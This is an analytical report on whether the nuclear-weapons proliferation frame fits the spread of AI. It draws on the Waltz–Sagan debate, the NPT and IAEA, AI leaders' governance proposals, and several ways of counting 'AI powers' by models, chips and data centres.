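# Whether a Weapons-Proliferation Frame Fits the Spread of General-Purpose AI

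## The nuclear debate and how it came to be applied to AI

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Governments have tried to limit it since the early years of the atomic age, mainly by controlling uranium and plutonium and by sending inspectors into civilian nuclear plants. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether the spread is as dangerous as most people suppose. In the past few years, company heads, former officials and academics have applied the vocabulary of that debate to artificial intelligence. They compare advanced chips with enriched uranium, ask how to keep powerful models away from "rogue actors" and call for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In this report, the "proliferation frame" means describing the spread of a technology as the acquisition of a dangerous weapon by more and more holders.

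Treating the spread of AI as weapons proliferation might lead people to take it more seriously and to draw on the institutions and lessons of eighty years with nuclear weapons. It might also be inaccurate, since hospitals, banks and schoolchildren use AI but have no use for nuclear weapons. Whether the comparison helps depends largely on what was argued in the nuclear debate, which was less one-sided than the word "proliferation" implies. One of the best-known contributions to that debate, for example, holds that the slow spread of nuclear weapons is a good thing.

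### Waltz: more may be better

That contribution came from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in his monograph *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*. Waltz preferred "spread" to "proliferation" because nuclear weapons had so far proliferated only vertically, meaning that existing holders gained more or better weapons, as the United States and the Soviet Union did by the thousand. Horizontal spread, to new holders, had been slow. Counting India and Israel, Waltz found seven nuclear states after 35 years, and he thought a doubling in the 1980s would be surprising. He reserved "true proliferation" for a rapid spread, which he did not want.

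Waltz starts from the premise that states must see to their own security because no authority stands above them. Whether they fight depends largely on what they would lose in a war compared with what they might gain. He distinguishes two ways of discouraging an attacker. In defence, a state makes itself too strong to overcome. In deterrence, it remains open to attack but threatens a punishment that would more than cancel the attacker's gains. Nuclear weapons make deterrence easy because they allow a state to hurt an enemy terribly without first defeating its army.

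Waltz argues that a government going to war with conventional arms may gamble because it expects even a defeat to do only limited harm. Britain and France, for example, entered the Crimean War hastily, on scant information, hoping for an easy win. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, by contrast, Kennedy and Khrushchev behaved with extreme caution. War between nuclear states puts their survival in question, and leaders need only a rough estimate of the damage to see the danger. A leader who wonders whether he will lose two cities or ten has stopped looking for narrow advantages. For the same reason, Waltz does not need leaders to be wise or even strictly rational, only "sensitive to costs", a phrase he credits to the strategist Shai Feldman. Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya were the stock examples of rulers whom nobody would trust with a bomb, but Waltz points out that both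 restrained themselves once punishment threatened their hold on power.

Waltz argued that poor and weak states can deter attacks too. An attacker who merely suspects that a few warheads will survive has reason enough not to attack, so a minor power could deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies and let its neighbours infer a larger number. He expected new nuclear states to spend less on arms races, because further weapons add nothing once a state can do unacceptable damage. He set three conditions: part of the force must appear able to survive an attack and strike back, its survival must not depend on firing early at what may be a false alarm, and nobody must be able to set it off by accident or without authority. He thought any state competent enough to build a bomb would meet these conditions, since it would have every incentive to.

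Waltz concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons is better than either no spread or rapid spread. Without any spread, he argued, some insecure countries would face ruinous conventional arms races and a high risk of war. Pakistan, next to a much larger India, was one of his cases. Rapid spread would unsettle relations between states, whereas gradual spread gives them time to learn to live with the weapons. He wanted Washington to judge case by case, pressing some countries not to acquire weapons and quietly tolerating others, but not to hand out bombs itself. He also granted that a small state might one day use its weapons, and that this could destroy that state or its neighbour. He thought the great powers would stay out of such a conflict, so the added danger to the world as a whole was small.

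Much of Waltz's confidence rests on the historical record. He found it odd that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an unhappy nuclear future," but that expectation is more reasonable if the past was less happy than he believed.

### Sagan: more will be worse

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, took up that point. He and Waltz later set out their opposing cases in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate*, to which Sagan contributed the chapter *More Will Be Worse*, revised from a 1994 article. Sagan accepts that nuclear war would be ruinous and that a state pursuing its own interest would avoid one, but he disputes the assumption that states act like single, sensible people. Armed forces hold the weapons, and they are large organisations that run on routine. They tend to accept the first tolerable option instead of looking for the best one. Their branches also compete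 for money and autonomy, and a choice that benefits a bomber command may not benefit the air force, let alone the country.

Sagan sets out three requirements for stable deterrence. No state must start a preventive war while its rival is still building a bomb, both sides must have forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate, and neither arsenal must be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. These overlap with Waltz's conditions, except that Waltz treated preventive war separately and thought it unpromising because the attacker would have to strike repeatedly or occupy the country. Sagan takes most of his evidence from the United States, partly because more is available there and partly because a professional military under firm civilian control should be the hardest case for his theory.

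Sagan argues that military officers are professionally inclined towards preventive war. They learn to define victory as the defeat of the enemy's forces, they favour the offensive, and they leave the post-war world to politicians. In 1953 and 1954 a US Air War College study called Project Control proposed that America take control of Soviet airspace and threaten massive bombing unless Moscow withdrew from Eastern Europe and gave up its alliance with China. The idea met with enthusiasm at a briefing for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. President Eisenhower had no moral objection to preventive war, but he asked a group of officers what they would do with a starving, ungoverned territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok once they had won it. In the early 1960s the Joint Chiefs argued, against the advice of senior diplomats, that strikes on China's nuclear sites were feasible. Sagan says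 that the wider political judgement of civilians held the military argument in check, though he does not say that the United States came close to attacking. He adds that in some future nuclear states the generals will be in charge.

Sagan's historical cases cast doubt on Waltz's assumption that states would build survivable forces almost automatically because no state wants fragile ones. In the mid-1950s the US Strategic Air Command planned to send its bombers in a crisis to overseas bases near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them. Air force rules also placed the facilities on each base close together to save on pipelines and roads. Analysts at the RAND Corporation pointed out these weaknesses, but the command resisted, and the plan changed only after the analysts took their case to more senior officials. The navy's leaders did not want missile-carrying submarines,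 now the least vulnerable part of the American arsenal, because the money would come out of traditional programmes. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure means of retaliation until the early 1980s.

Routine can also expose a force that should be safe from attack. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their missile sites in the patterns they used at home, and American photo-interpreters recognised the patterns. Sagan's clearest example comes from conventional war. In June 1967 Egypt's air force flew defensive patrols at dawn, when it expected an Israeli attack, and ended them at 7:30. The Israelis attacked at 7:45, while the pilots were at breakfast.

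Sagan's account of accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious failures are bound to happen in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or readily understands. Tight coupling means that the steps follow one another too fast, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. Large nuclear arsenals have both features. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles at a base in California and then launched the tenth over the Pacific as scheduled, apparently without anyone asking how Moscow might interpret the launch. Officers at a base in Montana rigged their missiles so that they could launch them on their own. On 28 October 1962, the American air-defence command received a false warning that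 a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape.

Adding safety devices does not reliably help, as one of Sagan's examples shows. The Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 armed with thermonuclear weapons circling above the radar station at Thule, Greenland, so that its crew could check whether a lost radar link meant a Soviet attack. In January 1968 a B-52 on this mission crashed near Thule. No nuclear explosion followed, but one would have seemed to confirm an attack, so the safety measure could itself have caused the false alarm it was meant to prevent.

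Waltz had asked why new nuclear states should find all this harder than the old ones did. Sagan answers that the old ones did worse than anyone knew, and that some new ones will have less money, cruder designs and weaker civilian control. United Nations inspectors who examined Iraq's bomb design after the 1991 Gulf War concluded that the device would have been on the verge of exploding even on the workbench.

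The absence of nuclear war fits both accounts. Waltz can take the near misses as proof that fear makes governments careful when it counts. Sagan attributes them to luck, and compares the superpowers' passage through the cold war to a walk across thin ice. Michael Krepon, a veteran of arms control, called the contest unfair in Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), since Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. But if Waltz is right, the spread of the bomb also saves lives by preventing conventional wars, which Krepon's comparison leaves out. Sagan is stronger on mechanism. Waltz relies on incentives, but Sagan shows that some organisations with every incentive to look after their weapons failed to do so for years at a time. Both men have in mind a small number of states that an enemy can find and punish, which is not a safe assumption about software.

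### The treaty and the agency

Governments followed neither scholar. In the 1960s the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, expected eight more states, including Sweden, Australia and Japan, to acquire the bomb by 1973, and many others to follow as the cost fell. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect pushed the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965 and produced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

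The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a bargain between five states that had already tested a bomb (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) and every other member. The five count as nuclear-weapon states and promise to work towards disarmament. The others promise not to acquire the bomb, and in return gain access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

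The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep the second promise. Governments founded it in 1957, before the treaty existed and four years after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech. They gave it two jobs: to help countries use nuclear energy and to make sure they do not turn it into weapons. Its inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with what a state has declared. The agency has no police force. If a state cheats, the agency can report it to the United Nations Security Council, where any response is a political decision.

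Nuclear safeguards work as well as they do because generating power requires neither enriching uranium to bomb grade nor extracting plutonium from spent fuel, while making an explosive requires one or the other. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) explains, the United States can therefore supply fuel and reactors to nearly 50 countries on terms meant to keep those two processes out of their hands. Inspectors know to look for these processes.

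### What spreads when AI spreads

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

An AI model like the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Developers start with arbitrary values, show the model enormous quantities of text and other data, and use a computer to correct the numbers slightly after each batch of examples. After weeks or months of this, the model can write, program and answer questions. The computing power required, known as compute, comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres and is very expensive for a frontier model.

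Training a model is expensive, but it happens once and produces a file of weights that can be copied for almost nothing. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model, and with more chips can run many copies at once. A developer that wants to keep control leaves the file on its own servers and lets customers send requests over the internet. Customers can then use the model without possessing it, and the developer can refuse a request or close an account. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can then download such an open-weight model, alter it and run it privately, and nobody can recall it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025) that after such a release "the whole world can use it for anything".

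Waltz's distinction between vertical and horizontal spread applies fairly easily to AI. Spread is vertical when a leading laboratory trains a better model, and horizontal when more organisations become able to train or run a capable one. But AI can spread much faster than nuclear weapons. Waltz counted seven holders of nuclear weapons in 35 years, while an open-weight model can have thousands of holders in an afternoon. Someone who receives a leaked bomb design must still find the uranium, whereas someone who downloads a model's weights needs only the machines to run it.

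### Who brought the frame to AI

People compared AI to nuclear weapons before the current systems existed; Bill Gates did so in 2019. In May 2023, OpenAI turned the comparison into a proposal for an institution. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), its leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. This international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how a developer deployed its model. The three men wanted projects well below that level, including open-source ones, left alone, and they warned against diluting the idea by applying it to ordinary AI.

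The proposal was narrower than the word "proliferation" suggests. The three men were worried about superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than people, and about the few projects that might build it. They did not say that each new owner of a chatbot adds to the danger. Altman repeated the call at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, and The Standard's *OpenAIs Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation* reports that he told the same audience that "democratisation" of AI was the best way for humanity to flourish. Together, these positions are close to the double job that governments gave the IAEA, which was to spread the useful technology and watch for dangerous use of it. *Lessons for AI governance from Atoms for Peace* points out that some other proposals borrow openly from that tradition. The difficulty is that separating the useful from the dangerous in this way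 may not be possible with AI.

Hassabis looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because of a different worry. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) reports that when an interviewer asked whether he feared ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the building of the first atomic bomb, he called for an international institution and held up the IAEA as a guide. He had described the problem to Perrigo as how to give good actors access to AI to cure diseases while keeping the same systems from bad actors, from individuals to rogue nations. That is a proliferation worry in the full sense, because it concerns who has the technology.

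By July 2026 Hassabis had a different model in mind. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported his plan for a standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American brokers under government oversight. Laboratories would at first submit their frontier models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Once the tests had been shown to work, all models, open or closed and whatever their country of origin, would have to pass them to enter the American market. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred an agency like the one that regulates aviation. But the fear behind Hassabis's plan had hardly changed. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could pose serious cyber, biological and nuclear threats.

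The fullest comparison of AI with nuclear technology is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* sets aside the usual comparisons with electricity, software and the printing press because they fail to bring out the danger to national security. It instead classes AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which are dual-use (they have both civilian and military applications) and can kill on a vast scale. Taken alone, this reason concerns only emphasis, since a comparison can direct attention to the right dangers and still be wrong about how the technology works.

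Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI chips resemble fissile material in how they work. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make. The amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the quantity of fissile material affects the yield of a bomb, and they cite analyses that put the correlation between training compute and performance on standard tests above 95 per cent. Chips are also physical objects, which a government can count and track more easily than ideas or data. On this basis they propose deterrence between great powers, nonproliferation towards terrorists and small pariah states, and economic competition. They assume that the United States and China will both have advanced AI and will hold each other in check by threatening sabotage, so the nonproliferation measures are meant for actors whom nobody can deter, not for keeping AI from China permanently.

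### Three claims in one frame

People who argue about the nuclear comparison often defend one claim while their opponents attack another. The comparison can be a description, that actors acquire AI much as states acquire weapons, by obtaining something others lack. It can be a prediction, that more holders will mean more danger or, for those who follow Waltz, less. It can also be a prescription, that somebody should restrict who holds the technology.

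A person can accept the description, the prediction or the prescription without accepting the other two. Waltz and Sagan agree on the description, that nuclear weapons are spreading, but make opposite predictions about the effects. Waltz's prescription was to relax opposition to the spread in some cases. Sagan wanted to keep opposing it, but he also advised countries that already had nuclear weapons to keep their arsenals very small, store the weapons in pieces away from the missiles and aircraft, and put civilians in charge of the warheads. Someone who firmly believes that the spread is dangerous can therefore still choose between keeping the weapons from new holders and making them safer in those holders' hands.

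With AI, the claims are even easier to separate. Someone could support Hassabis's 2026 plan, which would keep some models off the market, without believing that a model resembles a warhead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their recommendation on a prediction about particular uses. They would let a dual-use technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI-assisted virology and attacks on power grids in the restricted group. Someone could accept that judgement for virology and reject it for nearly everything else AI does.

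The three claims also need different evidence. Testing the description means examining how AI is made, copied and used. The prediction needs a causal account of what new holders will do, like those Waltz and Sagan each gave for nuclear weapons. The prescription can fail even if the description and prediction are both right, if the controls do not work or their drawbacks outweigh the harm they prevent.

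Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, writing in AI Frontiers, mainly dispute the description of AI as similar to nuclear weapons, and expect the case for nonproliferation policy to fail with it. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that most sectors use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions, whereas the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is in weapons. AI also, in their view, has no excludable input, meaning an indispensable one that a few suppliers can withhold, as they can with plutonium and enriched uranium. They add that AI's strategic value rises gradually as its performance improves, while even the oldest and crudest nuclear bomb transforms a state's strategic position.

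## Counting nuclear states and counting AI powers

Nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Asterisk gives that figure, as does nearly everyone else who writes on the subject. Talk of proliferation depends on a list like this, because people need to be able to tell when another country has joined it. There is no agreed test for what makes a country an "AI power", though people use the term as if a similar list existed.

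### What makes a nuclear state countable

A state's first nuclear test gives a clear date for when it became a nuclear power. A device either explodes or it doesn't, and an explosion is hard to hide because instruments in other countries detect the shock. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also sets an arbitrary but clear cutoff for legal status, defining a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. China qualified because it first tested in 1964. India first tested in 1974, so it can never qualify, however many warheads it builds.

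A list of nuclear states is informative because even a state's first crude bomb changes what its enemies dare to do. Waltz explained why by comparing missiles with battleships. When Britain launched the battleship Dreadnought in 1906, its longer range and heavier guns made older battleships obsolete, because battleships fought one another. Missiles do not fight one another, so short of a breakthrough in missile defence, an old warhead that can reach a city does the same harm whether or not the other side has a newer one. Waltz took the point from the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote of weapons that "do not have to fight their like".

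Some cases are still hard to classify. Israel secretly built a bomb in 1967, according to Asterisk, and has never acknowledged having one. India described its 1974 explosion as peaceful and did not test again until 1998. Waltz's total of seven in 1981 depended on whether he counted Israel and India. South Africa secretly built six warheads and then dismantled them, so the list can also shrink. When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil, though Moscow kept control of their use. All three gave the weapons up in return for economic and security assistance. These cases can change the total by only a few in either direction.

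Japan has no bomb, but it has a large nuclear industry, tonnes of plutonium separated from spent fuel, and plenty of engineers. Specialists call this nuclear latency, the ability to build a weapon quickly if the government decides to. Asterisk counts two dozen countries that keep some latency as a hedge. The treaty lets members enrich uranium and reprocess fuel for peaceful purposes, so a country can come within "a screw's turn" of a weapon without breaching its obligations.

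Latency is harder to count than possession, since there is no agreed standard for how quickly a state must be able to build a bomb. It has also been a poor predictor of which states would build one. In 1960 the British politician Denis Healey wrote that no country had yet resisted making nuclear weapons once it was physically able to. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have the capability by the 1970s, and after India's test the CIA named ten further countries with the potential and the incentive. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea went on to acquire the bomb, while most of the others could have done so but chose not to.

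### Ways of counting AI powers

AI development requires no equivalent of a nuclear test, and no treaty defines an AI power, so anyone counting AI powers must choose a criterion. A demanding one is that a country's developers train models at or near the frontier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found only seven countries with a model among the world's top 200. THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) lists how far each country's best model trailed the leader: the United States 0 months, China 5.3, South Korea 5.9, France 7.0, Britain 7.7, Canada 7.8 and Israel 11.6. Three of the seven qualify if "near" means within six months, and only the United States does if the criterion is having the leading model. Microsoft took OpenAI's GPT-5 as the frontier, and newer models have since overtaken it, so these gaps describe late 2025.

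Counting "notable" models gives a slightly different list. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, uses models that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand because they advance the state of the art, are historically important or are widely cited. In 2025 the United States produced 50 of these models, China 30 and South Korea 5. Canada, France, Britain and Hong Kong, which the Index lists apart from China, produced one each. Israel does not appear in the chart, which covers only selected places. A model needs only one author at a local institution to be credited to a country, and some models count for more than one country.

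Counting the countries that host AI hardware gives a longer list. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins sorted countries into a Compute North, whose data centres have chips suited to training models, a Compute South, with chips suited only to running them, and a Compute Desert, with neither. They later surveyed 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large data centres whose owners rent out computing power. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of these regions, in 33 countries, had AI chips. Twenty-four of the countries had chips for training, and the other nine had chips only for running models. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* puts the number of countries with AI chips at 32 and says that more than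 150 have virtually none.

These figures are probably too low. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the paper they come from, surveyed nine public cloud companies with about 70 per cent of the world market. The survey leaves out machines that governments, universities and private firms keep for themselves. It also dates from 2025, and companies have built a great deal since then.

But a country can have some chips suited to training and still be far from able to train a frontier model. Epoch AI follows 96 of the largest AI data centres, most of them in the United States. The biggest, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts, which is more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The five largest by electrical power are in two countries, because the fifth is in Johor, Malaysia, while the five largest by computing power are all in the United States. China had three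 of the 60 or so sites that Epoch was tracking in July, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*. Epoch acknowledges in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that its coverage has gaps, and smaller sites are the hardest to find.

The list of countries that make advanced chips is also short. Stanford HAI reports that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures virtually every leading AI chip. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a strict count of states could be zero. The United States joins the list if TSMC's new American operation counts. South Korea joins if the list includes makers of the specialised memory that AI chips need, since SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it. China has Huawei, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power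 as Nvidia, the leading American designer.

Chips also pass through many companies. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions that a country can occupy. Companies headquartered in Switzerland have links to nine of those positions, but work on Swiss territory accounts for only one. Vietnam has links to one position through its companies and four through work on its territory. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of the work is enough to show that a government has control.

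The loosest criterion is that a country's residents can run a strong open-weight model. Nobody seems to have published a count, but nearly every country must qualify, since the weights are free to download and people without suitable chips can rent them abroad. These models trail the best closed ones by some months, but they are far more capable than anything that existed a few years ago. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026) gives the closest measured figure, reporting that people in nearly 150 countries use AI. That includes any kind of use, even of chatbots that run on a company's servers in another country.

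| Criterion | Number of countries | Which | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train models at or near the frontier | 7, or 3 within six months of the leader | US, China, South Korea; then France, UK, Canada, Israel | Microsoft and THE Journal, figures from late 2025 |
| Hosts chips suited to training, in public clouds | 24 | Mostly in North America, Europe and Asia | ITPro, Oxford survey of 2025 |
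| Hosts one of the five largest AI data centres | 1 or 2 | US; also Malaysia if ranked by electrical power | Epoch AI, late 2026 |
| Hosts any specialised AI chips, in public clouds | 32 or 33 | As above, plus countries that can only run models | The Decoder and ITPro, same survey |
| Makes advanced AI chips or their memory | 1 to 4 | Taiwan; then US, South Korea, China | Stanford HAI and Epoch AI, 2026 |
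| Residents can run a strong open-weight model | Nearly all | No published count | Inferred from free downloads |

The choice of measure changes the order of the list of AI powers as well as its length. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) ranks countries by the share of working-age people who use AI, which matters because a country gains little from technology it doesn't use. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64.0 per cent and Singapore second with 60.9 per cent. The United States, which ranks first by most other measures, came 24th with 28.3 per cent.

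### Who holds the machines

The United States and China belong on any list, but even their relative size depends on the method, with defensible estimates of China's share ranging from just over 5 to about 18 per cent. Epoch's customs data suggest that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, reported from the same analysis that China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, a higher share because many of them are weaker models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which looked at large clusters, gave China 15 per cent of total performance. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025, but that figure excludes smuggled chips, which make up about a third of China's computing power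 in Epoch's middle estimate.

AI chips can be in one country and owned by a company from another. This has no close equivalent among the nine nuclear states, whose governments own their weapons. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. American firms also run 87 of the AI-equipped cloud regions in the Oxford survey, though only 26 such regions are in the United States. The closest nuclear parallel is probably Ukraine after the Soviet collapse, which would have counted as a nuclear power by the location of warheads but not by who controlled them. Counting Malaysia as an AI power because it hosts one of the five largest data centres raises the same problem, since hosting a data centre does not mean controlling it.

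Stanford HAI counts 85 AI supercomputers in China that are wholly or partly public, compared with 41 in North America and 44 in Europe and Central Asia. But these machines vary widely in size, and private companies own most of the world's capacity. A government can also rent private machines or order their owners to cooperate. How much of a company's capacity to count as its government's is a political judgement, and it could change overnight in a crisis.

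### Is the value of AI graded?

Horowitz and Kahn, writing in AI Frontiers, give a reason to doubt that a better index would eventually produce a proper list of AI powers. They call the strategic value of the bomb "binary" and that of AI "continuous", and they group AI with aircraft carriers, machine guns, combustion engines and electricity. Owning an early version of any of these does not transform a country's position, which depends on how good its version is. On this view, anyone who separates AI powers from the rest is choosing a cutoff on a continuous scale.

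Waltz's battleship example helps explain the difference. Many of the uses a state might have for AI involve competing against someone else's AI, as when one side uses a model to find flaws in software and the other uses one to repair them. In these uses, an older model loses value when a better one appears, much as older battleships did in 1906. A model used for tasks without an opponent, such as translating documents or reading X-rays, stays as useful as it was, but these tasks do not deter an invasion.

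Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence could have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting advantage over everyone else, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, but a small lead could still become decisive if AI systems sped up the research that produces their successors. Even so, a decisive lead would be a strange basis for a theory of proliferation, which concerns a growing number of holders. The second, fifth and ninth states to get the bomb all gained a deterrent, whereas a decisive lead in AI would by definition belong to one holder.

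The case for thresholds seems stronger for particular dangerous capabilities. Suppose a task has ten steps that must all succeed and, for simplicity, that a model gets each step right independently and has no second chances. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time on each step completes the whole task about 11 per cent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), while one that is right 99 per cent of the time completes it about 90 per cent of the time. A fairly ordinary improvement on each step therefore makes an unreliable assistant dependable. If the task is helping an amateur make a pathogen, that change could matter a great deal, and the model, like an old warhead, would not become harmless when somebody else acquired a newer one.

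In real tasks, people can retry failed steps, which makes the rise more gradual, and they still need materials and practical skill. Horowitz and Kahn, writing in mid-2025, thought it uncertain whether AI's help with such weapons was a real danger or a hypothetical one, and pointed out that having more physics PhDs also makes weapons of mass destruction easier to acquire. Their argument is about the value of AI as a whole, so it does not rule out a steep rise in one capability. If there were such a rise, a model would cross the threshold. If its developer published the weights, the "new holders" would be everyone who downloaded them, in any country, and a list of states would miss most of them.

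Another reply, based on latency, is that nuclear status is also a matter of degree. Japan's position differs from that of a country with no reactors, though neither has a bomb. One of Horowitz and Kahn's own examples supports this. They cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as proof of how much it matters to possess even a crude weapon. But Iran did not have one. Israel and the United States attacked because of how close they thought it was to getting one, so approaching the threshold had large consequences.

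"Binary" is therefore too strong a word for nuclear weapons, but they still differ from AI. Nuclear status rises gradually and then jumps. India's 1974 test prompted exporting countries to draw up a list of items that they would sell only under inspection, and to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Nothing comparable happened when South Korea produced a model that was 5.9 months behind the frontier, and it is hard to see why it would have. Being a year behind in AI also differs from being a year away from a bomb, because the AI frontier moves. After five years of doing nothing, a country that was one year from a bomb is still about one year away, while a country that was one year behind the AI frontier is about six years behind.

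### What a useful count would specify

Counting can still be useful, but "How many AI powers are there?" is too vague to answer. Analysts need to replace "AI" with a specific capability that an evaluator can test, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, or guiding an untrained person through work with a virus. They also need to specify whether they are counting governments, companies or anyone who can download a model, and decide whether a holder who depends on a foreign supplier qualifies. CSET, the Georgetown centre where Kahn works, notes that a state may seek independence in some parts of the technology while relying on foreign providers for others, so a single yes or no will often be wrong.

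What a country can do with a model often depends on how many copies it can run. The data centre with the most computing power, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. A ministry with a few hundred such chips may have the same open-weight model as a large company but be able to do far less with it. However, a single copy might be enough to provide dangerous advice on a pathogen, so the scale that matters depends on the capability. The count also needs a date, because a country can drop off a list of those near the AI frontier when others advance, whereas the list of nuclear states changes only when a state builds a weapon or gives up its arsenal.

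Once those details are filled in, people can disagree about something definite. One question is how many governments could, in December 2026, train a model within six months of the frontier using only chips inside their own borders. The answer is a handful at most. Another is how many organisations of any kind could run, on machines that no outsider can switch off, a model that passes a given test of hacking ability. If an open-weight model passes the test, the answer could be in the thousands, including many organisations in countries whose governments could not train a near-frontier model on domestic chips.

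## Is AI a weapon or a general-purpose technology?

Horowitz and Kahn write in AI Frontiers that AI is "not a weapon at all" and call it "a general-purpose technology." But "weapon" describes what something is for, and "general-purpose" describes how many uses it has and how it changes an economy, so a technology with thousands of harmless uses can also have one that works much like a weapon.

### What the terms mean

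A weapon is something people make or keep to injure, destroy or threaten. The definition has to mention purpose because almost anything can do harm. A kitchen knife, for example, is a weapon only when someone intends to hurt or threaten people with it. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. An enabling technology matters mainly for what it makes possible, as an aircraft engine matters for what aircraft do, and it can have quite a narrow range of uses.

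Economists use "general-purpose technology" more strictly. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in a 1995 article to describe the few inventions that drive growth across a whole economy, such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The three properties mentioned earlier (pervasive use, continual improvement and further inventions) come from their work.

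*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) explains what these properties require. To be pervasive, a technology needs both a wide range of users and a wide variety of uses. Nearly every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things, so they lack the variety. Most of the benefit comes from the further inventions. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which depended on better machine tools and a different way of distributing power.

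Nuclear fission is dual-use but not general-purpose. Ding and Dafoe say that its military applications are limited to nuclear weapons, though reactors also power submarines and aircraft carriers. A country can also keep a strong arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. All general-purpose technologies are dual-use, since armies use them too, but most dual-use technologies have too narrow a range of uses to be general-purpose. The boundary is fuzzy, and some scholars classify aircraft as general-purpose, though Ding and Dafoe do not.

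Chemistry is harder to classify because it is a science that supports many technologies. Its products go into almost everything people make, but a nerve agent is plainly a weapon. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* lists two treaties, the Geneva Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, as the response to the mass, indiscriminate effects of chemical weapons. The convention defines those weapons largely by purpose, so a toxic chemical made for industry or medicine does not count as one.

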